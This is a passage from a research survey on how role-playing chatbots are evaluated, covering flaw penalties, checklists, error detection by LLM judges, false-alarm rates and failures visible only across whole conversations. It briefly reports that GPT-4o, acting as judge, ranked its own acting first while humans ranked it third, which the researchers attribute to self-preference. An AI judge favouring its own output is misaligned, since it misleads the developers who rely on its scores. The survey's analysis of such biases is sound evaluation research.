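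| BLEU | 75.3% |

If these figures are shares of pairwise preferences, guessing would score about 50%. Each part of the procedure improved GPT-4o's results a little, but replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, improved them much more. DeepSeek-R1 also did almost as well without the original dialogue, which is encouraging for characters like Ines who don't come from a book.

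BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a scene shares with the original, matched human judgements more closely than GPT-4o's flaw lists did. The test may have favoured BLEU, because the human judges had read the original dialogue and their favourite model, CoSER-70B, was trained on dialogue from novels and had the highest BLEU score. GPT-4o ranked its own acting first overall, while the human judges placed it third of seven. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own writing.

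None of these comparisons includes plain grades from the same judge, so they can't show that listing flaws improved the scores. They also test only the totals, because the human judges gave overall marks. The listed flaws could be wrong or incomplete even when the totals rank the models correctly.

### Wider gaps, but scores that don't carry over

Penalties seem to have the advantage of spreading models' scores further apart. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five models on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging both. In PersonaGym, the judge rates a character's interview answers on a five-point scale, while in CoSER it penalises flaws in acted scenes. These are the results for characters from well-known works.

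| Model | PersonaGym rating | CoSER score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 4.68 | 22.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 33.30 |
| Mistral-Small | 4.58 | 31.30 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 4.53 | 38.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 20.67 |

The ratings fall within 0.18 points of each other near the top of the scale. The penalty scores span more than 17 points and rank the models differently, with DeepSeek moving from fourth to first. However, acting in an 18-turn scene is harder than answering an interview question, so the change of task may explain much of the difference. The wide spread also doesn't prove the scores are accurate, since the size of the deduction is arbitrary.

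The study also shows that a summed penalty, like a grade, can hide a decline in one dimension. Jun and colleagues compared one model before and after a training stage intended to align it with human preferences. In scenes dominated by immoral characters, its score for character fidelity fell from 13.44 to 7.01. But storyline quality improved from 26.66 to 39.95, which raised the average over three dimensions from 15.37 to 17.79, so anyone who looked only at the average would think the model had become better at playing villains.

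Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Qwen3-8B, at 20.67 in the table, scored 64.5 on the version of CoSER used by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*. The scenes and judges were different, and Li and colleagues also changed the length correction:

s = 100 − 5 × max(0, Σv − 0.3 × T/4)

A 20-turn scene with 10 points of severity in one dimension scores 80 under the original formula and 57.5 under the new one. The new formula also limits scores to between 0 and 100, so a flawless scene can no longer score 130.

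Changing the judge also changes the scores. Li and colleagues had three LLMs score the same scenes by an untrained Qwen3-4B, and the averages were 57.1, 58.7 and 67.0. The judges also disagreed about whether training the model with one fixed rubric had made it better or worse. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) runs CoSER conversations for 30 turns, which is another reason to compare scores only within a study. *ACTOR* (2026) explicitly does this, testing all its models under one procedure instead of comparing their scores with the original paper's.

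### Flaws tied to numbered statements

A list of flaws alone doesn't make clear what the judge is comparing the text with. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by splitting a character's profile into numbered "persona atoms", each a single testable statement. They freeze a story partway through, have LLMs play the characters from there, and interview each character at five checkpoints. For every violation in an answer, the judge gives the atom's number, a severity from 1 to 5 and the evidence. A reader can then trace the deduction to both the profile and the answer, whereas Peng and Shang's APC score can be traced only to the profile.

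The judge also deducts points if a character speaks as an AI, reveals something it shouldn't know or fails to show something it should.

In the paper's worked example, a restorer called Caspar recalls five fresh flowers in a coffin and five or six chairs facing the room, and the interviewer asks what this suggests to him. He suspects a ritual or performance. The judge finds three violations:

| Atom | Why the answer violates it | Severity |
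|---|---|---|
| C03 | Caspar should look for an ordinary explanation first | 3 |
| C06 | He should be more sceptical in public than in private | 2 |
| K02 | He should still be explaining the matter away to himself | 2 |

The severities add up to 7, so Caspar scores 65. But all three entries describe much the same lapse, which is that he voices his suspicion too readily. If the judge had listed it once, with a severity of 3, Caspar would have scored 85. Overlapping statements in a profile can lengthen the list of flaws even when the answer stays the same.

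It is also debatable whether Caspar did anything wrong. Finding a meaning in the chairs is a natural response to the question, and a lot has happened to him in that house by the third checkpoint. The prompt tells the judge not to penalise legitimate developments in the story, but it contains only the question, the answer and the atoms, so the judge cannot take earlier events into account when listing flaws.

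### Are failures easier to agree on than successes?

The Chinese company MiniMax penalises failures in its Role-Play Bench because it considers misalignment objectively detectable but alignment subjective. This is plausible. People could disagree about the best way for Ines to greet a stranger, yet still agree that she shouldn't own a phone. The chat study by Finch and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more about most specific faults than about most ratings.

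But the argument works much better for some breaks than for others. To decide that "You can stand by the stove" is not a flaw, a judge has to decide that it is reserved enough for Ines, which is a judgement about alignment. The same goes for Caspar's suspicion. Severity is no more objective, as the three lists for Ines show.

The audit in *EvoRS* shows what a more objective list might look like. Li and colleagues study a way of training models in which an LLM keeps revising the scoring system, and they took their role-play training prompts from Role-Play Bench. To audit the results, they first read conversations by the untrained model and fixed a list of four failure types:

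| Failure type | What counts |
|---|---|
| Broken format | Missing or misplaced tags, speaker labels or blocks that the prompt requires |
| Out of character or "meta" text | Speaking as an AI assistant, discussing the instructions or commenting from outside the story |
| Contradiction of the visible context | Conflicts with the location, relationships, earlier actions, what the character knows or what has just happened |
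| Taking over the user's role | Deciding what the user feels or does, or leaving the user nothing to respond to |

An LLM auditor then looks for these failures without knowing which method produced the conversation. It may not invent new types and is instructed to prefer no label to a weak one. A conversation fails if it contains any of the four types, regardless of severity.

This list would probably catch Ines's phone if the conversation mentioned the year. Her gushing might well pass, because nothing on the list directly covers personality or style. Li and colleagues deliberately left out broader qualities, such as depth of character, and kept failures that are easy to audit. They also use "out of character" more narrowly than Shin does, in a sense closer to the gamers'. So the audit is more objective partly because it leaves out the hardest questions about a persona.

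The untrained Qwen3-4B failed in 13.0% of conversations. After training with EvoRS the rate was 10.0%, and after training with four rival methods it was between 15.5% and 22.0%. If the audit covered the benchmark's 200 conversations, EvoRS's improvement was from 26 failures to 20, which could easily be chance. The gap between EvoRS and the worst rival, 20 failures against 44, is much less likely to be chance. These rates combine all four types of failure, so they don't show how often a model spoke as an AI.

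Li and colleagues also report how often auditors agreed, but for a separate audit of one pattern, in which a model pads its turns with generic drama and repeated emotion. Three LLMs checked the same 50 scenes for several versions of the model. Pairs of them agreed on 86% to 94% of turns, but padding was rare, so high agreement could be expected by chance. Two auditors who each flagged a random 6% of turns would agree on 89% of all turns.

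Comparison with human labels provides stronger evidence. On 60 conversations, two of the LLMs matched the majority human label 90.0% and 88.3% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.667 for both. With EvoRS, the padding rate fell from 6.06 to 5.25 per 100 turns. People and LLMs can evidently agree fairly well on a narrowly defined fault, but this doesn't show how well they would agree on the four failure types, let alone on whether Ines is too friendly.

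### Empty lists and cautious characters

An empty list gets full marks whether the text is flawless or the judge has overlooked every flaw. Li and colleagues had this problem when they tried using flaw listing for part of their scoring system for writing tasks. The judge returned empty lists, which the formula converted into passes, and they treated the trial as a failure to diagnose. In translation, too, hurried annotators listed far fewer flaws than careful ones.

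Penalties also favour a chatbot that avoids risks, for example by repeating "State your business" over and over. To discourage this, CoSER's rubric counts a lack of initiative and goals as a flaw, but the judge must again decide how much initiative is enough.

*ANIMASK* shows how a character can pass interviews while avoiding what the persona calls for. Across six models and 40 stories, average interview scores were between 87 and 96. Yet only seven of the 240 simulated stories ended with a character achieving a goal, and many stalled with everyone waiting. The author resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 original stories.

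One character, Isolde, values her supremacy above any moral restraint. She said so at every checkpoint and scored 100 for her traits each time, but when her persona called for a forceful act, she chose a more cautious one. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. When a persona called for crossing a line, for instance by threats or theft, the character did something milder 20% of the time, compared with 3% when it called only for pursuing a goal by ordinary means. Interview scores barely correlated with how often the persona changed a character's choices (between −0.22 and 0.09). A judge that lists flaws in what Isolde says about herself can't detect this problem, so it would have to examine what she does.

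### Yes-or-no checklists

With a checklist, by contrast, someone writes yes-or-no questions before seeing the response, and the judge answers each one. In *RPA-Check*, Rosati, Colucci and colleagues (2026) generate such lists in four steps: they define broad criteria, expand them into yes-or-no items, filter out subjective or redundant items, and have an LLM reason through the rest. They tested the method on LLM Court, a training game with five legal scenarios. Models with 8 to 9 billion parameters sometimes followed procedure more consistently than larger ones, which tended to go along with the user.

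A checklist for Ines might ask whether she:

1. keeps her sentences short
2. stays wary of the stranger
3. mentions only things that existed in 1880
4. avoids speaking as an AI
5. attends to the lamp.

She passes the last two and fails the others, so her score is 40%. The judge no longer has to choose severities, and gushing can't add extra entries to the list. But gushing once lowers the score as much as gushing ten times, and the phone affects the score only because someone included the third question. Easy questions can also inflate the score. With five more questions that any response would pass, Ines would get 70% for the same six sentences. The redundancy filter in *RPA-Check* should remove duplicates, such as the overlapping atoms in Caspar's case, but it may keep easy questions, which aren't necessarily redundant.

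Li and colleagues compared checklists, flaw penalties and graded scores on the same pieces of writing, with 20 pieces for each kind of problem. Pieces that relied on invented authority, such as unsupported statistics, averaged 0.96 out of 1 on checklists and 0.71 on graded scores, but only 0.42 under flaw penalties. Pieces with leftover template text scored 0.94 on checklists and 0.51 under penalties. Checklists were more useful for incomplete pieces, which scored 0.72 on them. These were writing tasks without personas, but using both methods would also suit Ines. A checklist could catch a reply that leaves out her wariness, and a flaw list could catch a reply that gives her a phone, even if nobody had thought to check for one.

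## How well do automated judges notice breaks in character?

Checklists and flaw lists both depend on the judge noticing that something is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving judges text with known errors. In some tests, the whole response doesn't suit the persona. In others, researchers insert a single error and check whether the judge lowers its score or marks the right words. Hardly any tests use role-play dialogue in which people have marked the breaks in character, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

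### Responses written for someone else

The three test sets in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* mix responses that fit a persona with responses that don't. The easy set keeps the response and swaps the profile for its opposite. For example, a writer who wants to celebrate a finished book with "something creative" fits an open-minded profile, but not a close-minded one. The hard set uses neighbouring traits. For example, it might pair an agreeable profile with a response meant for an extravert in the same scene. The third set comes from a multiple-choice benchmark with one right response and three wrong ones. For example, Pinocchio, who is innocent and naive, should find deer and birds magical, not remark that watching wildlife is "a serene experience".

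When LLMs rated consistency directly on a scale of 1 to 5, they gave fairly high ratings to many mismatched responses in the hard set. The paper plots these ratings but doesn't report what share were high, so the clearest figures come from comparisons between consistent and inconsistent versions.

The paper's own method, PRISM, replaces the single rating with three questions about the response. They cover what the speaker is trying to do (task framing), how the speaker treats the other person (interpersonal stance) and how the speaker uses language (linguistic style). Each question has three possible answers tailored to the persona. For Ines's stance, they might be:

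- A: guarded and distant
- B: mixed or hard to tell
- C: warm and trusting.

The judge doesn't write an answer. PRISM reads the probability that the model assigns to each option, rescales the three so that they add up to 1, and averages the probability of A:

PRISM score = (P(A) for task + P(A) for stance + P(A) for style) / 3

If Ines's response got 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, her score would be 0.6, and the low figure for stance would suggest what was wrong.

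The table gives results for the hard set, where each group has one consistent version and two inconsistent ones. The first measure is the share of comparisons that the consistent version wins, with half credit for ties, so guessing would score 50%. The second is the share of groups in which it beats both others outright.

| Judge | Method | Comparisons won | Groups won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
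| Llama 3.1 | Direct rating | 58.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | PRISM | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral | Direct rating | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Mistral | PRISM | 71.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Direct rating | 71.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | PRISM | 80.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct rating, after considering the three qualities | 79.1% | 46.6% |
| Three people, 50 groups | Direct rating | 90.5% | 75.0% |

PRISM helped all three open models, but the last column overstates its advantage. That measure counts a tie as a failure, and ratings from 1 to 5 tie far more often than averaged probabilities do. On the first measure, Qwen2.5 with PRISM was less than two points ahead of GPT-5.4.

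The easy set shows how much ties matter. Each group has only two versions, so the number of ties can be calculated from the two measures. Llama's direct ratings favoured the right version in 55% of pairs, tied in 31% and favoured the wrong one in 14%. With PRISM, Llama favoured the right version in 93% and the wrong one in 7%, which removed the ties and halved the errors. GPT-5.4 tied in 3% of pairs and never favoured the wrong version.

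The three questions may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Llama answered only the question about style, it won about 76% of comparisons in the hard set, the same as with all three. Reading probabilities instead of a written rating might account for much of the gain, but the paper includes no test of this using a single overall question. PRISM needs access to those probabilities, so the paper has no results for it on GPT-5.4.

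Some of the "wrong" responses in the hard set may not be out of character. In one example, the profile describes someone warm, cooperative and empathetic. The mismatched response, meant for an extravert, thanks a friend for being an amazing partner and offers to buy dinner, which an agreeable person could easily do. A judge who gave both this response and the intended one a 4 would be marked wrong, but might be right that neither contains a break.

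In these tests, the mismatch also runs through the whole response. For Ines, an example would be a reply written for a cheerful innkeeper, which is easier to spot than one gushing sentence after five curt ones. PRISM can identify which quality is off, but not which sentence. In a check on 450 responses, people also considered the quality PRISM scored lowest to be violated in 63% of cases in the hard set and 75% in the easy set.

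Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, compared judges with human preferences instead of constructed mismatches. Each test item has two conversations that differ only in the chatbot's last message, and three annotators decided which was better. For role consistency, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 66.9% of the time and GPT-5 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. CharacterRM, the reward model behind CharacterEval's ratings, agreed 56.3% of the time. A model that Ding and colleagues trained on human rankings of role-play responses reached 80.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 71 pairs, so small differences could be due to chance. The message that annotators rated worse may also be in character but duller.

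### Planting one error at a time

A planted error gives a cleaner test because the researchers know exactly what has changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *S2-MAS*, using persona descriptions rather than dialogue. The descriptions were of households in survey data, and the judges could check them against 44 data fields on matters such as income and debt. The team put one error into each of 100 descriptions and counted how often two LLM judges lowered the relevant score by at least one point out of five. The totals vary slightly because some of the judges' answers were invalid.

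| Planted error | DeepSeek Flash lowered its score | GLM Flash lowered its score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 18 of 25 | 23 of 23 |
| Unsupported addition | 11 of 25 | 23 of 24 |
| Omission | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Contradiction | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

The usual way of validating a judge would not have revealed this difference. On the original descriptions, the two judges gave the same score 498 times out of 500, and both were within one point of the average human score 94% of the time. But 88% of the human scores were 4s or 5s, so a judge could come close to them almost every time by giving everything high marks.

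GLM was sensitive to contradictions in descriptions, but it often also lowered its scores for qualities that the contradiction hadn't affected. Only 58% of its scores for those unaffected qualities stayed at 4 or above, compared with all of DeepSeek's. A developer using GLM would know that something was wrong but might look for the problem in the wrong place.

Omissions would be harder to judge in dialogue, because a description always has to cover certain fields, while Ines doesn't have to show her distrust in every line.

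### Noticing a break and preferring it

A judge can recognise that a chatbot has dropped its role and still prefer that response. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to choose between paired responses and compare them on 87 qualities. In one pair, the user greets "Obi One Kenobi". In one response, the chatbot plays the Jedi master and asks what brings the user to this planet. In the other, it says it is an AI called "Obi", not Obi-Wan, and offers to help.

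Twelve of the 21 LLMs preferred the second response to the role-play, while six of seven people preferred the role-play and one abstained. Eighteen of the LLMs rated the role-play more interesting and none rated it less interesting, while 17 rated the second response more open about its limitations. The LLMs mostly identified the same differences as the people did, but more of them evidently gave priority to candour.

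Cao and colleagues found that even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities they had both compared. Learning new weights for those qualities from reference labels, without changing the judges, raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. For role-play, this suggests asking separately whether the chatbot stayed in character, then deciding explicitly how much that should count.

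The Obi-Wan pair is weak evidence about how often judges prefer a reply that breaks character. It is one of 23 cases that the researchers picked for their human study, nearly all because the LLMs disagreed about them. The chatbot also had no profile telling it to be Obi-Wan, so a judge could reasonably think that a greeting with a misspelt name doesn't oblige an assistant to play him. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a chatbot whose prompt told it to be Ines.

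### Errors in what a character knows

*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice mistakes while playing a role. Its benchmark, RoleKE-Bench, covers nine famous historical and fictional characters. The researchers collected 495 facts the characters should remember, then made two false versions of each and turned them into questions.

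One version contains an error that the character should be able to correct. Beethoven, for instance, is asked whether he remembers Karl Amenda teaching him the violin, when his teacher was Franz Rovantini. The other version mentions something the character couldn't know. Martin Luther King is asked whether he is the son of Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language. King should deny it and also be puzzled by the names. A chatbot that answered, "No, I'm not the son of the creator of Python," would fail.

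GPT-4o caught 44% of the errors about familiar facts and 52% of those about unfamiliar ones. Llama 3 70B caught the most errors about unfamiliar facts, 65%, but only 33% of those about familiar ones. The paper reports an average of 60% on familiar facts for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but this must be a mistake because the model scored lower than that in all four categories being averaged. Weighting those categories by size gives about 47%.

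A small change to a familiar fact may be harder to notice because the rest of the question sounds right. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in one model, whose internal representations of true questions closely resembled those of questions with errors about familiar facts. For GPT-3.5, the best remedy also depended on the type of error.

| Help given to GPT-3.5 | Familiar facts, errors caught | Unfamiliar facts, errors caught |
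|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 25% |
| Four worked examples | 26% | 61% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 47% | 28% |
| Both | 64% | 82% |
| Both, plus steps for recalling facts and doubting the question | 74% | 86% |

The passages supply the right fact, and the examples show the model how to react to something outside the character's world. This fits the CHARACTERBENCH result described earlier, where a judge assessed memory much better when given the fact to check.

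RoleKE-Bench tests how well models play characters, so its figures aren't error rates for judges. A judge doesn't have to stay in role while checking facts, which should help. But a model that accepts Amenda as Beethoven's teacher while playing Beethoven could well miss the same error when grading another model in that role. The benchmark's own judge had an easier task, because its prompt explained which error to look for. Three people vetted the questions, but the study has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

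### Recognising who is speaking

To decide whether a line sounds like Ron Weasley, a judge needs some idea of how Ron differs from Hermione. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with two-turn dialogues from English novels and Chinese scripts. The model is told who speaks first and has to choose the second speaker from four candidates, each with a profile. The wrong candidates have profiles similar to the right one's. A third set uses videos in which experts explain a topic to people at five levels, from children to fellow experts.

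The researchers started with over 110,000 dialogues. They dropped very short replies and any case where the model Qwen-max gave the right answer more than 50% confidence, which left 28,565 difficult ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 68.8% of the speakers, and most others got between 40% and 60%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%.

But the students didn't take the same test as the models. Each student judged 50 cases that DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider the comparison conservative because these cases were hard for a model, but they may have been easy for people, and the full set could contain more dialogues that are ambiguous for everyone. People were probably better than these models, which date from the first half of 2025, though not necessarily by 22 points.

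One published mistake shows how style can mislead a judge. Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, then tells the other person his suspicions. The reply, which is Ron's, is measured and a little exasperated. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron only 10%, partly because Ron is usually more reactive. If it had been grading the reply for style, it might have marked it as out of character for Ron.

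Zhou and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that a model can't judge a role properly unless it can identify the speaker, since a judge normally knows which character it is grading. Still, identifying the speaker is closer to judging style than a fact-check is, and it has definite right answers. Two models that ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play did worse on this test than the general models they came from, so role-play training doesn't seem to make a model a better judge.

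### Marking the right words

The strictest test asks a judge to mark the faulty words in a text. Researchers compare its marks with human ones using precision, the share of its marks that are right, and recall, the share of real errors that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 if the marks match completely and 0 if none do. Studies define a match differently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports one measure that counts two spans as a match if they share at least one character, and another that counts all the characters they share.

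| Task | Two people | An LLM and people |
|---|---|---|
| Translation errors, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Translation errors, by character | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Minor translation errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Major translation errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

The LLMs came closest to people on major errors and did much worse on minor ones. The category closest to a lapse in manner is wording that is inappropriate for the context. Its F1 was 0.07 between people and about the same between LLMs and people, so a low score for the LLM doesn't show that a person would have done better. Almaghout and colleagues also cite a much wider gap in results from the 2025 WMT conference, where the best automatic judges had a character-level F1 of 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 for people.

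Some of the difficulty is in reporting where the errors are. The LLMs had to quote each error and give its position, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted text. Almaghout and colleagues recovered the positions by searching for the quotes. A program that checks Ines's lines could avoid this problem by numbering the sentences and asking for the number of the sentence that contains each error.

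In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in summaries and agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.28 to 0.34, counting any overlap as a match. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.16 to 0.20 against one of them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between LLMs and skilled annotators on tasks that included marking translation errors and propaganda techniques, but the LLMs made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers, at a fraction of the cost.

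*JuICE* (2026) studies passages that are plausible in themselves but wrong for their setting. For example, a story set in Bangladesh might put someone in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. These errors are closer to breaks in character than translation errors, which are defined by a source text. The researchers collected 1,050 long responses for users in four countries. Two native speakers and two LLMs marked errors in each response, and the dataset kept only the 7,470 errors confirmed by every person who checked them.

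The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were actual errors. Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages and was right about 55% of them, but it found only 36% of the errors. These recall figures include errors that LLMs had helped to find. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

The LLMs were weakest on errors that depended on connotation or context. Such errors made up 46.5% of those found by people, 24.0% of those found by GPT-5.1 and 39.1% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro. The judges found more of these errors when given definitions and examples of them. Ines's phone resembles the kind of cultural error that can be checked. Her gushing resembles the subtler kind, although her profile would give the judge something explicit to compare it with.

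### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector far better than those in *JuICE* would raise many false alarms if breaks were rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 sentences, of which 3% are out of character. It catches 90% of the breaks (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and passes 95% of the good sentences (its specificity). It therefore flags 27 of the 30 breaks, plus 5% of the 970 good sentences, or 48.5 on average. The share of flags that are right is

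27 / (27 + 48.5) ≈ 36%

Nearly two flags in three are false alarms. The result depends heavily on how common breaks are.

| Sentences that are OOC | Sentences flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 3% | 7.6% | 36% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 89% |

False alarms also make chatbots look more alike. The chatbot in the second row breaks character three times as often as the one in the first, but the detector flags only about 1.3 times as many of its sentences. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

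true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the second row, (0.0755 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.03, the true rate. The correction works for averages, but the developer can't use it to determine which flags are correct.

If 3% of sentences are breaks in character, an automated judge's specificity would have to rise to about 97.2% for half of its flags to be right, and to 99.7% for nine in ten to be right.

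Another option is to send the flagged sentences to a second judge. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 24 of the 27 real breaks and two or three of the false alarms, so 91% of the confirmed flags would be right. But LLM judges can share biases. In the *S2-MAS* study, both judges rated the overall fidelity of the original descriptions 0.775 points higher than people did.

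Judges can perform much better in tests than in use because breaks in character are so common in the tests. In the PRISM test sets, between half and three quarters of the items were inconsistent. The DramaBench judge flagged so few lines that it can't have raised many false alarms, but it could have missed many breaks.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have tested both whole-response judging and segment judging on the same human-marked breaks in role-play dialogue. Shin's annotators did not label breaks. Peng and Shang's raters graded only whole answers, and Abdulhai's rated only single lines. The *EvoRS* auditors matched human labels for padding, not persona.

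Some human checks aren't independent of the judge. In *ArcANE*, annotators who rescored 50 items saw the LLM judge's verdict first. They changed its scores by less than 7.1 points out of 100 on average. This shows that they found the scores acceptable, but not that they would have given the same scores on their own.

A direct comparison would start with ordinary responses from current chatbots, of several lengths and with detailed character profiles. At least three people would read each conversation and mark any breaks without seeing an LLM's verdict. The researchers would record disagreements, since a judge shouldn't be penalised for missing a break that only one reader in three perceived.

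The same LLM would then judge every response in four ways. It would give an overall rating, list flaws and then give a rating, score each sentence with the conversation as context, and score each sentence alone. Sentence scoring takes many more calls, so the LLM should also make that many overall ratings and average them. Otherwise, sentence scoring might do better only because it uses more computation.

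The researchers could put the methods on a common scale by measuring how well each one separates responses that contain a break in character from those that don't. For sentence scoring, they could use the worst sentence's score or the number of flags in each response. They would also report how often each method identified the right line, except for overall ratings, which don't point to specific lines.

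Edited pairs of responses would help to explain the results. In one version, Ines gushes at the stranger, and in the other, a person has replaced that sentence with "Stay if you must." If the judge gives both versions the same overall rating, researchers could ask it whether anything in the first was out of character. A judge that then names the gushing sentence can recognise the break but didn't count it in the rating, while one that still finds nothing has probably missed it.

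The experiment does not have to be very large. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires roughly 140 breaks. If 3% of sentences are breaks, annotators would need to label about 4,600 sentences, or a little over 300 responses of 15 sentences each. The responses in *JuICE* contain 33,621 sentences, about seven times as many.

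## Which failures cannot be seen in a single segment?

Marking breaks line by line can miss failures, because a conversation can go wrong even when each of its lines would pass. It can also wrongly flag a line that conflicts with the profile but is right for the character at that moment. And a chatbot may keep talking much as before after it has stopped treating the character as itself.

### Good replies in a bad conversation

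*DynSess* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a chatbot that ends every reply with a question, whatever the user's mood. Asking an upset user "Did something happen?" is good once, but a judge who sees one turn at a time could give every such reply top marks for engagement. Ines could develop the same fault by ending every reply with "What of it?" The phrase is curt enough for her and contradicts nothing she has said, so a check that compares her lines with each other would pass it too.

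In DynSess, a simulated user talks to the chatbot, normally for ten turns, and an LLM judge reads the whole session. For each quality, the judge picks out behaviours from a fixed list of good and bad ones. Each has a positive or negative weight, and the score is

score = baseline + Σ weights of the behaviours found

with a cut-off at each end of the scale. This resembles flaw listing, except that good behaviour also earns points. Zhang and colleagues set the baselines and weights using a small number of sessions that people had rated.

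To test the judge, three professional annotators held 50-turn conversations with five models, using eight characters, and rated the models. The table shows how often each version of the judge ranked two models in the same order as the annotators did. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Quality | Whole session, with list | Whole session, no list | Turn by turn, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive ability | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
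| Human-likeness | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Role consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Contextual coherence | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

When the judge scored turn by turn, it got the order for interactive ability wrong four times out of five, an accuracy of 0.20. This is much worse than guessing, so it was probably giving high scores to something the annotators disliked, such as constant questions. The paper compares this result with the full method's 0.83. But the turn-by-turn version apparently also lacked the list of behaviours, so a fairer comparison is with the 0.73 the method scored without that list.

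The evidence is weaker for role consistency, the quality closest to staying in character. Five models make only ten pairs, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.43 amounts to two pairs. CharacterEval's reward model reached 0.57 when the researchers averaged its single-turn scores. All these judges graded whole replies, so the test doesn't cover scoring individual sentences.

Judging whole sessions is also difficult. The judge agreed with people most at around ten turns and less in longer sessions. It also gave higher scores than people did, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaging 4.88 for role consistency from the judge and 3.37 from people.

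Some gradual failures are visible in single lines. In the paper's Batman conversation, the model CoSER-70B starts well, then begins to mirror the user and ends up sounding like a generic AI assistant. A turn-level judge rated it highly based on early turns. The same judge might well have caught the problem from the last few lines, so the high rating was partly due to the choice of turns.

Mirroring is harder to catch while it is happening. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban use "echoing" to describe an agent gradually taking on its partner's manner. If a chatty visitor gets Ines to add one more word to each reply, no reply is much talkier than the one before. But a program that already scores every sentence could plot the scores in order and count how many replies end the same way. Nobody seems to have tested how many slow failures this would catch, though it would take almost no extra work.

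### Forgetting a shared history

In winter, the boatman tells Ines that his wife has died. In spring, she asks him, "Wife well?" The line is as terse as her profile requires, so only someone who remembers the winter conversation would know that anything is wrong.

*Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tested AI companions for this kind of failure. Its audit, ANCHOR, contains 2,008 synthetic conversations with 27 personas, played by four models under various schedules and memory settings. The models averaged 44.4% on 110 multiple-choice questions testing memory of what had happened in the conversations. On questions about the user's situation, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and no memory setting consistently solved the problem.

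The 44.4% does not measure whether a chatbot stays in character, because Ines could forget the funeral and still be in character, or remember it and break character by gushing about it. Wu tested staying in character separately, with a hidden 102-item questionnaire and judgements of single turns. The two methods gave conflicting results, and the questionnaire results also varied with the evaluator, the model playing the role and the part of the persona being tested.

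As with Isolde, a chatbot can describe a persona that it doesn't act out, so a questionnaire isn't a better measure just because it is broader. *Stable Personas* reports an example from about 60 conversations with the model GPT OSS. Between turns 6 and 18, the model's average self-rating barely moved, from 27.4 to 27.9, while observers' ratings of the persona fell from 17.1 to 12.7. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) cites further evidence that stable self-reports don't reliably predict behaviour, and a finding that self-reports and LLM judges can agree in ways that human ratings don't support. If Ines gets full marks on a questionnaire but a judge flags her lines, the lines deserve a closer look.

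### Characters who change

In *ArcANE*, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks Harry Potter for help. The right answer depends on when in the story Harry is asked. He refuses early on, hesitates later, and agrees by the end of the arc. A judge with a single profile of Harry would have to mark at least one of these answers wrong.

The benchmark calls such developments "arcs". Each arc follows one aspect of a character, such as a value or a relationship, and divides the novel into phases. LLMs extract the arcs, then write situations and a reference answer for each phase. The full set has 4,854 situations for 87 characters from 19 novels. For the five novels used in the main test, human annotators accepted 205 of 223 proposed arcs.

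The researchers gave six models different kinds of background, including chapter summaries, retrieved passages and the arc up to the chapter in question. An LLM judge scored their answers against reference answers from 1 to 100. That arc did best for all six models, beating the next best background by 2.2 to 8.4 points. Its advantage was larger in situations further from anything in the novel, where there is no passage to look up. The comparison somewhat favours the arcs, because the same automated procedure produces both the arcs and the reference answers.

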